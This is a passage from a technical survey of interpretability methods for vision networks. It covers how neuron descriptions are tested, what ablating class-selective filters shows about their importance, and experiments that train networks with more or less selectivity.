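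*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) tested four kinds of autoencoder on artificial data with known features. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, although they accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. The paper also used activations from real networks to compare trained autoencoders with versions that constrained either the patterns, or when they were active, to random values. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and the trained ones 0.90. The scores were also close for predicting concepts from a few patterns (0.69 and 0.72) and for editing the network's behaviour (0.73 and 0.72). An interpretability score for a vision autoencoder therefore means little without a random version's score for comparison.

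Single units may also describe a network better than is often assumed. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that certain neurons in language models give as sparse a description as autoencoders do. It is unclear whether this applies to convolutional filters, but the rotation experiment suggests that they too are more than arbitrary mixtures.

### Judging a description over the whole response range

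Researchers have usually tested a description by asking people whether it fits the top-activating images. Oikarinen and colleagues instead measured the correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of the described concept across all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. A description scores lower on this measure if the neuron doesn't respond to many examples of the concept or responds to other things.

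Having raters label every image would be expensive and inaccurate. Three raters per image would cost about $600 for a single description, and the raters were wrong about 13 per cent of the time. If a concept appears in 50 of the 50,000 images, one rater with that error rate would correctly mark about 44 of those 50 and wrongly mark about 6,500 others.

Oikarinen and colleagues reduced the cost by showing raters mainly images that were likely to affect the correlation. These activated the neuron strongly and were judged to contain the concept by SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. The calculation gives each image less weight the more likely it was to be chosen, which corrects for the uneven sampling. To deal with the errors, they combined the answers using Bayes' rule, so that one "yes" for a rare concept counted as weak evidence. Each description needed only 90 images and two raters, and cost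 72 cents to evaluate.

They tested five methods on 100 neurons from each of two networks. One was ResNet-50, a convolutional network, where the neurons were filters from the last block with their maps averaged to one number. These are the average correlations for ResNet-50, with SigLIP left out of the step that combined the answers:

| Method | Correlation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations, limited to one concept | 0.178 | 0.011 |
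| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.158 | 0.013 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 | 0.013 |
| INVERT | 0.126 | 0.009 |
| MAIA | 0.122 | 0.013 |

Linear Explanations scored highest, but its lead of 0.02 over Describe-and-Dissect, which uses a language model, could be due to chance. If the errors of the two averages are independent, the lead has a standard error of about 0.017. The lead was larger when SigLIP helped combine the answers, perhaps partly because this version of Linear Explanations also uses SigLIP to find its concepts. Oikarinen and colleagues think the method did well because it fits the whole range of activations, while most of the others focus on the strongest ones and produce overly specific descriptions.

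All of these correlations are low, which matters more to someone labelling filters. A correlation of 0.178 means that the description accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation in the filter's activation. Rating errors probably lower the figure, but the best one-concept method reached only 0.24 when SigLIP replaced the raters. In that automated test, a version of Linear Explanations that uses class labels scored 0.18 with one concept and 0.29 with an average of 4.4 concepts. Labels may therefore score poorly partly because no single phrase can describe some filters.

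### Generating new images to test a label

A description also predicts how the filter will respond to images that nobody has shown it yet. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, test this prediction with an image generator:

1. Keep only neurons whose strong responses stand out, with a 99th percentile at least about ten times the median.
2. Take the 20 images that activate the neuron most, crop them to the active region, and group similar crops.
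3. Use CLIP to choose two phrases for each group.
4. Generate new images from each phrase and run them through the network.
5. Count how many exceed the level that only 1 per cent of ordinary images reach. The result is the phrase's *activation rate*.

For one neuron in ResNet-18, the top images suggested two descriptions, "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". The activation rate was 26 per cent for the beards and 98 per cent for the coat, so the test ruled out the beards, even though they had looked plausible in the original images.

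In the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, Ji and colleagues' method had an average activation rate of 86.3 per cent, compared with 57.9 for CLIP-Dissect and 45.0 for Network Dissection. This comparison overstates their method's advantage because they discard every phrase that scores below the initial average and then recalculate the average, which necessarily raises it. If three phrases score 20, 60 and 100 per cent, dropping the lowest raises the average from 60 to 80. Without this step their method scored 72.9 per cent, which is fairer to compare with CLIP-Dissect's 57.9, although they also leave out neurons without a clear preference.

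The test is good at rejecting labels but weaker at confirming them. A filter that responds to every furry animal would pass as a detector of curly coats, because the test doesn't include straight-haired animals. The generator may also add things the phrase doesn't mention. If "curly dense coat" mostly produces pictures of poodles, the filter could be responding to their faces.

### A human test that people could partly guess

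Another test measures how well people can predict a neuron's responses, without using a description of the neuron. As *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) describes it, participants see nine images that activate the neuron strongly and nine that activate it weakly, then choose which of two new images also activates it strongly. In a large earlier study, participants scored 83 per cent for ResNet-50 and 80 per cent for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

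In a control experiment in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the nine strong images with images from the middle of the neuron's range, around rank 25,000 out of 50,000. These contained almost no information about the neuron. Participants still chose correctly 60.0 per cent of the time for ResNet-50, over 2,480 trials, and 53.6 per cent for the transformer, over 1,840. They could use the weak images to rule out an answer. If the weak images all show corn and one of the two new images does too, the other is the better guess, even for someone with no idea what the neuron detects.

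Most of the original scores therefore did depend on the strong images, but the comparison between the networks is unreliable. ResNet-50 scored higher than the transformer, but its score was 23 points above its control result, compared with about 26 points for the transformer. Comparing networks by their single neurons can also mislead. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested convolutional networks and found that superposition affects some networks more than others, which can hide real differences between them.

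The 2026 study replaced the choice task with two tasks that participants could not solve by elimination. Participants either clicked where they expected a feature to be active in a new image, or described the feature in their own words. The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on six vision transformers, and the analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people. On the clicking task, where chance is 50, the median score was 86 for a transformer trained on labelled images and 71 to 80 for four general-purpose models of similar size.

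Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. They were most confident about the features of DINOv2, which had the lowest clicking score of the six models. Colin and colleagues also found that participants did better with models whose features were active in small, compact regions. This correlation is across only six models, but it makes sense, because a compact region shows the observer what to look at.

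### Selectivity in larger models

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, found that only a minority of neurons become cleaner in larger networks, even though having more units might reduce the need for superposition. They studied transformers, including vision models with up to 5 billion parameters, and looked for neurons that recur in separately trained models. They matched two neurons if each was the other's closest counterpart, judged by the correlation of their activations on the same inputs.

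The number of matched neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With a power of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many matched ones, so the matched share falls by 60 per cent. Untrained models had few matches and did not show this trend.

To measure selectivity in the vision models, Dravid and colleagues showed a multimodal language model the 20 images that most activated each neuron, with the active regions marked, and asked whether a single visual feature explained them all. In larger models, the answer was "yes" for a larger share of the matched neurons and a smaller share of the rest. If convolutional networks behave the same way, a filter picked at random from a larger network may be harder to label.

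The language model's judgments were somewhat informative. In a separate test, it used each neuron's top 20 images to predict which of ten new images would activate the neuron, and was right 79 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. But five of the ten were the next-strongest images and the other five came from the weaker half of the range, so the test left out moderately strong responses. Neurons also looked cleaner when the model was given fewer images, and the results began to settle only at about 20. The gap between matched and unmatched neurons remained regardless of the number of images, which makes the comparison more trustworthy than the percentages. The DINOv3 family of models did not follow the growth pattern, possibly because its training places extra constraints on the intermediate layers.

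### Using the pictures to form hypotheses

Despite these problems, looking at a filter's strongest images can help an analyst decide what to test. Network Dissection only covers the concepts on its list, and an analyst needs a description before computing a correlation. Looking at the images takes seconds and can suggest a concept that nobody thought to list. Geirhos and colleagues accordingly recommend synthesised images for exploring a network but not for confirming a conclusion, and advise viewing them together with real images.

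To test the filter that seemed to detect clocks, the analyst could collect or generate images of round clocks, square clocks, plates and wheels, using none of the images that suggested the label. If plates activate the filter almost as strongly as round clocks do, and square clocks do not activate it, "round object" is a better description. The analyst can then check the new description against a random sample of images from the whole range of responses, weak ones included. Even a description that passes this check covers only what activates the filter, not whether the network uses the filter.

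## Removing class-selective filters from trained networks

Ablation can show whether a trained network uses a filter. In 2018, two groups ablated class-selective filters and reached conclusions that seemed to conflict. Morcos and colleagues found that removing highly class-selective filters did no more damage than removing unselective ones, and suggested that selective filters might even be harmful. Zhou and colleagues replied that removing a single class-selective filter can badly damage recognition of particular classes.

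Both results can be true, because the first group measured performance over all classes together and the second looked for the class whose performance dropped most. Removing filters does reduce performance on single classes, but a filter's selectivity only weakly predicts this damage.

### Damage to overall performance

Morcos and colleagues tested a fully connected network for handwritten digits (MNIST), an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer residual network for ImageNet. They fixed one unit at zero, or one whole feature map in the convolutional networks, and recorded how much the loss (the error score that training is designed to minimise) rose on test images. They then compared this rise with the unit's selectivity index.

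The rank correlation between a filter's selectivity and its importance was 0.095 in the digit network, so selectivity barely predicted importance. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so more selective filters tended to matter less. In the ImageNet network, removing selective filters did no more harm than removing unselective ones.

Some of a negative correlation like this can come from mixing layers. Selectivity rises with depth, and in all three networks removals did more damage in early layers than in late ones. Here are four invented filters:

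| Layer | Selectivity index | Damage when removed |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.1 | 5 |
| Early | 0.2 | 6 |
| Late | 0.7 | 1 |
| Late | 0.8 | 2 |

Within each layer the more selective filter matters more, yet the rank correlation over all four filters is −0.6. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, which Amjad and colleagues proposed as the explanation. When they compared neurons within a single layer of their fully connected ReLU networks, the most informative and selective neurons were generally the more important ones. The relationship was weak in networks with batch normalisation.

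However, mixing layers cannot fully explain the CIFAR-10 result. Morcos and colleagues also calculated the correlation for each layer separately, and the negative relationship still appeared, mostly in the early layers. The late layers showed no relationship.

Removing many filters together, however, shows that selective filters close to the output do matter to overall accuracy, at least collectively. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) removed more and more filters from ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet, either at random or starting with the most selective. They did this separately for each of the network's four successive groups of layers. Random removal did more damage in the first three groups. In the last group, removing the selective filters did more damage, and this held across ten separately trained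 networks.

### Batch normalisation spreads the information

Batch normalisation, which usually improves accuracy on new images, gave Morcos and colleagues another reason to doubt the value of selective filters. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with and without it. The filters in the batch-normalised networks were much less selective, and removing many of them reduced accuracy less than in the other networks. Yet these less selective filters had more mutual information with the class.

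These two changes are compatible. With ten equally common classes, a filter that outputs 1 on one class and 0 on the rest has a selectivity index of 1 but only 0.47 bits of mutual information with the class. A filter that outputs 1 on five classes and 0 on the other five has an index of only 0.38 but 1 bit of mutual information. Batch normalisation seems to favour filters of the second kind, which divide the classes into larger groups.

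The batch normalisation result supports the claim that a network can do well without highly selective filters. It is weak evidence that selective filters do harm, because batch normalisation also changes many other things about training.

Batch normalisation also affects the comparison between the two groups' results. Morcos and colleagues measured importance in convolutional networks that used it, whereas the AlexNet behind Zhou and colleagues' best-known result did not. When Zhou and colleagues added it, removing a single filter did less damage to the worst-affected class. Randomly switching off half of the fifth layer's filters during training reduced the damage much more, but made the fourth layer's filters more important to individual classes.

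### Damage to single classes

Zhou and colleagues removed filters one at a time from AlexNet and ResNet-18, trained on either ImageNet or Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. One filter in the fifth layer of the Places AlexNet responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms.

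Overall accuracy is the average over the 365 classes, each of which has 200 test images, so a fall of 0.2 points means that the class accuracies fell by a total of

0.2 × 365 = 73 points.

Youth hostels and bedrooms account for 38 of these points. The other 363 classes lost 35 points in total, or about 0.1 each. The network classified about 146 fewer of the 73,000 images correctly, and 76 of those showed youth hostels or bedrooms. These figures are approximate because the published accuracies are rounded. The true overall drop could be from 0.1 to 0.3 points, and at the lower end the other classes would have gained slightly overall.

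Removing a class-selective filter could plausibly improve accuracy on some classes. A network without its bed filter should be less likely to mistake a living room for a bedroom, and Zhou and colleagues found small improvements in a few classes.

With 365 classes, removing a filter could take one class from perfect accuracy to zero and lower the average by only 0.27 points. An analyst looking at overall accuracy would probably dismiss that filter. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so a loss of 23 points in one class would lower the average by 2.3 points unless other classes improved. Averaging over classes therefore reconciles the two studies for ImageNet and Places, but it does not explain why the selective CIFAR-10 filters mattered less than the others.

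Many filters besides the bed filter affected accuracy on individual classes. Removing a filter that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the filters in AlexNet's fifth layer, removing the filter lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

### How much of the largest drop is noise

The largest accuracy drop among 365 classes will look like damage even if the filter does nothing useful. Suppose that removing the filter changes the predictions for borderline images at random, so that in every class 2 per cent of images go from right to wrong and 2 per cent from wrong to right. Each class gains and loses about four of its 200 images, but the gains and losses rarely cancel exactly. The class with the largest net loss would typically lose about eight images, or 4 points. In ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes with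 50 test images each, the largest net loss would be about five images, or 10 points.

A search that also covered all 256 filters in the layer would typically find a loss of 6 or 7 points on Places by chance. Losses of 23 and 50 points are far larger than that. A loss of 10 points is also fairly convincing on Places, but it would mean little on ImageNet.

Zhou and colleagues also removed several filters in succession, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. On average, removing five filters lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of random filters made a negligible difference.

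This control shows that a class does not depend on just any five filters. It does not correct for selection, because each chosen filter is the one of about 256 whose removal caused the largest measured loss at that step, whereas the random filters were not chosen by their effect. If the same images were used to choose the filters and to measure the loss, chance could account for up to 4 points per step under the assumptions above, or up to 20 of the 28 points in total.

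Their other control is fairer. They applied a random rotation to the layer, as in the Network Dissection experiment, then removed the resulting mixtures of filters one at a time and again took the largest class drop. A large drop could arise by chance as easily with these mixtures as with single filters, but removing single filters did more damage.

For each class, Bau and colleagues ranked the 512 filters in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 by how much removing each one reduced accuracy on training images. They then removed the top-ranked filters and measured the effect on images not used for the ranking. Accuracy was scored on telling that class from all others, so guessing would give 50 per cent.

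| Filters removed | Accuracy for "ski resort" |
|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% |
| All except the 20 most important | 77.7% |

Removing the 20 most important filters for a class left an average accuracy of 53.0 per cent across all 365 classes, which is close to guessing. The strong dependence on a few filters therefore also holds for new images.

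These filters also matter to other classes, though. With 20 filters listed for each of 365 classes, each of the 512 filters appears on about 14 lists on average. The four most important filters for ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees, which are also common in other scenes. Removing all 20 ski resort filters lowered the network's overall accuracy from 53.3 to 52.6 per cent. Losing the ski resort class completely would lower it by at most 0.27 points, so most of the drop must have come from other classes.

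Which classes lose accuracy can also depend on the training run. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) removed each of 20 units from the first hidden layer in 20 small networks, and found that some networks had more specialised units for certain classes than others did. Finding a bed filter in one network therefore doesn't show that another network depends on one.

### Predicting which class will suffer

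A filter's selectivity is a poor guide to its importance to any single class, which makes ranking filters by selectivity less useful. In *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) put the correlation between a filter's selectivity and the largest drop in accuracy its removal causes for any class at about 0.22 in magnitude, based on data from Zhou and colleagues. This accounts for roughly 5 per cent of the variation in the ranks. Some highly selective filters were critical to a class, but many were unimportant. Zhou and colleagues also confirmed that removing more selective filters tends to do less damage to overall accuracy.

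They then tried to predict which class each removal would harm most. They trained a simple classifier on the fifth-layer filters of three AlexNets and tested it on the 512 filters of two others. The classifier was right for 38.1 per cent of the test filters when given each filter's selectivity for every class. It was right for 38.3 per cent when given class correlation instead, and for 38.7 per cent when given each filter's match with labelled concepts, only three more filters than with selectivity. Combining all three measures gave 39.1 per cent.

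This is much better than guessing among 365 classes, but it is still wrong about three times in five. Noise may explain some of the errors, since 200 images are too few to tell reliably which of two similarly damaged classes was damaged more.

Removing a filter may also cause fewer errors in its preferred class than in a class it contributes less to, if the preferred class normally wins by a wider margin. Suppose the bed filter adds 3 to the "bedroom" score of bedroom pictures, which normally leads the next class by 5. In pictures of youth hostels, the filter adds 2 to the "youth hostel" score, which normally leads by only 1. Removing the filter reduces the bedroom lead to 2, so the network still classifies bedrooms correctly. But the youth hostel score now trails by 1, so the network misclassifies youth hostels.

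A better prediction has to include what later layers do with the filter's output. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, estimated each filter's contribution to the winning class score. A simple version of this estimate is

contribution = h × ∂y/∂h,

where h is the filter's activation, y is the class score and ∂y/∂h is how fast the score changes as the activation changes. They mainly used a more robust version that averages over several activation levels.

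In ResNet-50, a sparse autoencoder identified groups of filters that contribute together. For the class "black widow", removing 2 per cent of a layer's filters, chosen from the two groups most closely related to the class, greatly reduced accuracy on that class and barely affected others. Across ImageNet classes, destroying recognition of a class required removing fewer filters when the groups were based on contributions rather than activations.

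### Zero or the mean

Removing a filter means fixing its output at some value, and the choice of value affects the result. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing many filters at their average activation did more damage to their CIFAR-10 networks than fixing them at zero, so they used zero.

Fixing a filter at zero can disturb a network less than fixing it at its mean if the filter usually outputs zero. Suppose a filter outputs 10 on one image in ten and 0 on the rest, so its mean is 1. Fixing it at 0 leaves its output unchanged for 90 per cent of images. Fixing it at 1 changes its output for every image and adds a weak false signal to most of them. If many filters are removed, these signals could accumulate.

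By contrast, filter F1 in the earlier worked example has class means of 5.0, 4.8 and 4.9, so fixing it at its overall mean changes very little. Fixing it at zero lowers its activation by about 4.9 on every image. Later layers never received such a low value from this filter in training, so the network may fail even if it didn't use the small differences between classes.

A filter with a high, steady output has a low selectivity index. Zeroing filter outputs could therefore exaggerate the importance of unselective filters and contribute to the negative correlation in the CIFAR-10 network. Morcos and colleagues compared zeroing outputs with replacing them with their mean only when removing filters cumulatively. Repeating the single-filter measurements with the mean would show whether the correlation depends on zeroing.

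Other researchers have reached different conclusions about which value is gentler:

- Amjad and colleagues found that the mean was slightly less damaging than zero in a few of their fully connected networks.
- Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, chose the mean for convolutional networks because it preserves the average signal that later layers receive.
- *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that zero is the harsher choice in transformers. All components there add their outputs to a shared stream, so a missing output can disturb parts of the model that have nothing to do with the one removed.

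*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a language model component. One alternative is to use the component's output on another input, which keeps the values realistic. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) includes a method for seeking the constant that does the least damage. If a filter appears important under several of these methods, that conclusion does not depend on an unusual replacement value.

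Zhou and colleagues removed a filter by setting its weights and bias to zero. This silences the filter in a plain AlexNet, but may not in a network with batch normalisation. If normalisation follows the convolution, it subtracts the stored mean from that zero and adds its own shift, leaving a constant that may not be zero. The analyst should therefore set the filter's final output directly.

### Redundant filters

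Redundancy can hide a filter's importance. Suppose two identical filters each add 2 to the "dog" score, which leads the next-highest score by 3. Removing either filter cuts the lead to 1, so the network still answers "dog", but removing both puts "dog" behind by 1. An analyst who tested the filters separately would conclude that neither mattered.

Amjad and colleagues found similar redundancy in a layer of 500 neurons. The network lost its ability to classify only after they removed about 250 of the most informative and selective neurons, yet 100 of those 250 were enough for full performance.

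A redundant filter is not always safe to remove. *Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix and colleagues, 2019) describes a case of two identical filters with very different outgoing weights. If the weights are 11 and −9, the pair acts like one filter with a weight of 2. Removing the first filter leaves a weight of −9, which could completely change the network's answer, even though the second filter contains the same information. A large effect from removing a filter therefore does not prove that it was the only source of that information.

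Casper and colleagues also varied the width of the image networks ResNet-18 and Inception-v3. As each network widened, the number of units that could be removed without changing its answers grew faster than the network itself. A filter that looks essential in a narrow network might therefore look unimportant in a wide one, where more units can replace it.

Ghorbani and Zou took redundancy into account by measuring a filter's effect in many partial networks. If V(S) is the network's accuracy when only the filters in the set S are working, the importance of filter i is

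φᵢ = average of [V(S with i) − V(S)],

where the average is over all orders in which one could add the filters, and S is the set added before i. This is the *Shapley value* from game theory. Suppose that a network is always right if at least one of two identical filters is working and always wrong otherwise. The first filter added raises accuracy from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each gets a value of ½. Removing them one at a time would have given both a value of 0.

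Inception-v3 has 17,216 filters, far too many to test every order of removal, so the researchers sampled orders at random and concentrated on the filters that might be among the 100 most important. Removing the top ten reduced accuracy on ImageNet from 74 to 38 per cent, and removing the top 20 reduced it to 8 per cent. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. More of the most important filters were in early layers, where they responded to general properties such as colour and stripes. This fits the finding that filters need not be class-selective to affect overall accuracy.

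In one study, researchers found class-specific filters by excluding the fifth of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy, then measuring how much the rest contributed to accuracy on one class. For "carousel", removing the top ten reduced accuracy on the class to 20 per cent, and removing the top 20 reduced it to 8 per cent. Such filters were more common in deep layers. In the four classes shown, this method was better at finding filters whose removal lowered class accuracy than removing filters one at a time or ranking them by response strength.

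### Weight size as a predictor

Engineers often shrink networks by deleting the filters with the smallest weights. The usual measure is the *L1 norm*, the sum of the absolute values of a filter's weights, which Barrett and colleagues describe as one of the best signals of a feature map's importance. In the Places AlexNet, Zhou and colleagues found that removing filters with larger norms did more damage both to overall accuracy and to the worst-affected class. A filter's selectivity was associated only with damage to the worst-affected class.

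Morcos and colleagues checked their result indirectly by comparing class selectivity with weight size. The two were unrelated in the ImageNet network and negatively related in the CIFAR-10 network, whereas they should be positively related if both predicted importance.

Like the class mean, the L1 norm depends on a filter's scale, which is partly arbitrary. Ghorbani and Zou found that ranking filters by a similar norm of their weights was less effective than ranking them by Shapley value for finding the filters that a class depended on.

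Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, tested the assumption for individual weights, which they call "neurons". A three-by-three filter that spans 256 maps contains 2,304 weights, so the results do not show whether filters with large L1 norms are important.

Chen and colleagues compared the largest 10 per cent of weights with the 10 per cent whose removal most reduced accuracy. The two sets overlapped by at most about 25 per cent. Two unrelated sets would overlap by only 10 per cent, so large weights are more likely than others to be important, though Chen and colleagues call the overlap low. They also caution that removing one weight from a large network changes accuracy so little that the ranking by importance is noisy.

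In another experiment, the researchers set a tenth of the weights to zero, kept them there, and retrained the rest for 20 passes through the training data. This tests whether the network can compensate for losing those weights, not whether it was using them. The networks recovered almost completely from losing any tenth except the one with the largest weights. Without that tenth, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 stayed near chance on CIFAR-10. The lasting damage came mainly from removing a narrow band around the largest 0.1 per cent of weights, and the networks could recover from losing other large weights.

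Chen and colleagues suggest that the network may have lost too much capacity. They do not report how much the results vary between runs. Batch normalisation is another possible explanation. Its learned scales start at 1, far larger than a typical convolutional weight, and make up about 0.04 per cent of the parameters in ResNet-18 and 0.1 per cent in ResNet-50. If the ranking included these scales, removing the top band would have permanently disabled whole filters. Repeating the experiment with only the convolutional weights, ranked separately in each layer, would test the batch normalisation explanation.

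## Training networks with more or less class selectivity

Removing a filter from a trained network cannot show whether the network had to learn a selective filter, because the later layers adapted to that filter during training.

Removing a filter can make class selectivity look necessary when it isn't. Suppose a network tells four classes apart with four filters, each of which fires for one class. Removing the filter for class A would ruin recognition of A, but another network could do equally well with three filters that each fire for two classes, as in the earlier example of neural collapse. Redundancy can cause the opposite mistake, by making a property the network depends on look unimportant.

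Leavitt and Morcos (2020) avoided both problems in *Selectivity Considered Harmful* by controlling selectivity during training, so each network could adapt to having more or less of it.

### A selectivity term in the loss

They added a second term to the loss that training minimises:

loss = −Σ y_c log ŷ_c − α μ_SI.

The first term is the usual cross-entropy, where y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and ŷ_c is the network's predicted probability for class c. In the second term, μ_SI is the mean selectivity index, averaged over the filters in each layer and then over the layers, so that wide layers do not outweigh narrow ones. A negative α penalises selectivity, a positive α rewards it, and zero gives ordinary training.

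The size of α sets how heavily the loss weighs selectivity against accuracy. With α = −1, lowering the mean selectivity index from 0.35 to 0.22 reduces the loss by 0.13, as much as raising the probability of the correct class from 0.50 to 0.57 on every image would. With α = −20, the same change in selectivity reduces the loss as much as raising that probability from 0.05 to 0.67 would.

Rescaling a filter's output does not reduce the penalty, because it leaves the index unchanged. A network could reduce the penalty by adding a constant to the output, which the next layer can then subtract. For example, if a filter's class means are 3 and 1, its index is 0.5. Adding 8 makes the means 11 and 9 and lowers the index to 0.1. However, Leavitt and Morcos found that the penalty also lowered precision over each filter's most activating images. An added constant cannot explain that drop, because it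 does not change the order of the images.

Leavitt and Morcos trained ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, which has small photographs in 200 classes, and trained ResNet20 and a network similar to VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. For each value of α, they trained 20 networks from different random starts. They did not apply the term to the output layer, which has to be class-selective.

### Less selectivity costs little, and more is harmful

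| Network | Change in mean selectivity index | Effect on test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.22 | Rose from 51.57% to 53.60% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.12 | No detectable change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 to about 0.09 | No loss |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 to about 0.01 | Loss of about 2 points |
| VGG-like, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 to about 0.07 | Loss of 0.5 points |
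| VGG-like, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 to 0.03 | Loss of about 1 point |

ResNet18's 2-point gain is much larger than the margins of error, which are below 0.2 points. Accuracy also improved at every α that Leavitt and Morcos tested from −0.1 to −2.5, so the result does not depend on picking the best value. In the version of their paper published in 2021, they added ResNet50 on Tiny ImageNet, which gained about 1 point.

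These results are strong evidence that the networks did not need most of their selectivity, but weaker evidence that selectivity was hurting ResNet18's performance. Many penalties that restrict what a network can learn reduce overfitting, and Tiny ImageNet has only 500 training images per class, so the selectivity penalty may have helped ResNet18 in the same way. Comparing it with an unrelated penalty of similar strength would help to separate the two explanations. On CIFAR-10, neither network improved.

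Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in all three original networks. ResNet18's accuracy fell a little even at α = 0.1 and dropped to about 25 per cent at α = 5. ResNet20 had lost 5 points by α = 0.7.

Leavitt and Morcos tested two simple explanations for this damage. The first was that many filters in ResNet20 had stopped responding to anything. Replacing the ReLU with a version that lets through a fraction of each negative value revived all of these filters, but accuracy still collapsed. The second was that filters had reached a high selectivity index by responding to very few images. At α = 0.7, however, most filters in ResNet20 still responded to more than 80 per cent of the images.

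The effect also depended on the layer. Penalising selectivity in only the first three layers improved ResNet18 and made little or no difference to ResNet20. Penalising it in only the last three layers improved ResNet18 by less than half a point at best and made ResNet20 worse. Selectivity therefore seems more useful near the output, as the removal experiments also suggested.

Robustness matters as well as accuracy on ordinary test images. Ranadive and colleagues cite follow-up work by Leavitt and Morcos in which more selective networks were more robust to adversarial attacks (small changes designed to fool a network), while less selective ones were more robust to naturalistic distortions.

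### Selectivity hidden in combinations of filters

A network could satisfy the penalty by moving its selectivity from single filters into combinations of filters. Selectivity in such combinations is called *off-axis selectivity*. Suppose one filter outputs 6 on class A and 5 on class B, and another outputs 5 on A and 6 on B. Each has an index of 0.09. But subtracting the second output from the first and applying a ReLU gives 1 on A and 0 on B, which is perfectly selective.

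Leavitt and Morcos checked for this in two ways. The first used canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which looks for weighted sums of one layer's activations that match weighted sums of another's. The CCA distance between two sets of activations is zero if one is just a rotation of the other. They compared the distances between networks trained with the same penalty to the distances between penalised and ordinary networks. If the penalty had only rotated the activations, the distances would have been similar. Instead, the penalised networks were farther from the ordinary ones than from each other, except at the weakest penalty in ResNet18. The penalty therefore did more than rotate the activations, but the distances do not show that the other change was a loss of selectivity.

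The second check measured selectivity directly. For each layer, Leavitt and Morcos used validation images to search for the rotation of the activations with the highest mean selectivity index, then measured the index on test images. The stronger the penalty, the lower this index was. This is good evidence that the penalty reduced selectivity overall.

It doesn't show that no selective combinations remained, for several reasons:

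- The index is an average over as many combinations as the layer has filters. In a layer of 512 filters, ten perfectly selective combinations would add at most 0.02 to it.
- A rotation cannot give every feature its own direction if the layer has more features than filters, as in superposition.
- Leavitt and Morcos call the result an upper bound, but their search improved the rotation in small steps and may have missed the best one.

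In the last two convolutional layers, the highest selectivity index found for a combination of filters barely changed with the penalty. Selective combinations are expected in the last layer, because the output layer computes class scores from weighted sums of that layer's activations. Near the output, the penalty may have mostly moved selectivity from single filters into combinations.

The best rotations always had a higher index than the single filters, but the difference doesn't measure hidden selectivity, because Leavitt and Morcos subtracted each combination's lowest value before computing its index. That subtraction alone can raise the index. In the earlier example, if the filter's lowest value were 8, subtracting it would turn the class means of 11 and 9 back into 3 and 1.

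### Selectivity in early training

Ranadive and colleagues investigated why networks learn class selectivity if they do not need most of it. They measured selectivity after each epoch, or pass through the training data, in the four groups of layers of their ResNet-50 networks.

Selectivity rose sharply in all four groups within about the first fifth of the first epoch. Over the next few epochs it fell quickly and settled at a lower level in the first three groups, but it stayed high in the last group, at about 0.7. Removing the most selective filters from the first and third groups also did more damage in the early epochs than later, though removing random filters did more damage throughout.

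They then penalised selectivity in the first three groups with α = −20, starting at different times:

| When the penalty applied | Result |
|---|---|
| From the start of training | Much lower accuracy, with no recovery in 60 epochs |
| From epoch 1 or any later epoch up to 5 | Almost the same accuracy as without a penalty |
| For the first four epochs only | Lower accuracy at first, with recovery by epoch 20 |

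The first epoch therefore seems to be the sensitive period, but suppressing selectivity during it does not do permanent damage. The strength of the penalty also matters. At α = −1, which gave the best accuracy in Leavitt and Morcos's ResNet18, Ranadive and colleagues found little difference between penalising from the start, penalising from epoch 5 and not penalising at all. The two studies are compatible because a network can learn well under a mild penalty but not under a very strong one applied from the start.

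Ranadive and colleagues suggest that selective filters give the network a crude way to classify images early in training. If a filter in an early layer responds more to dogs, the network's shortcut connections can carry that response to the output layer, which can use it to raise the "dog" score while the deeper filters are still nearly random. Once the deeper filters can combine fur, ears and other features, an early-layer filter that detects a texture shared by many classes may be more useful. The selectivity that remains in the early layers would then be left over from the start of training.

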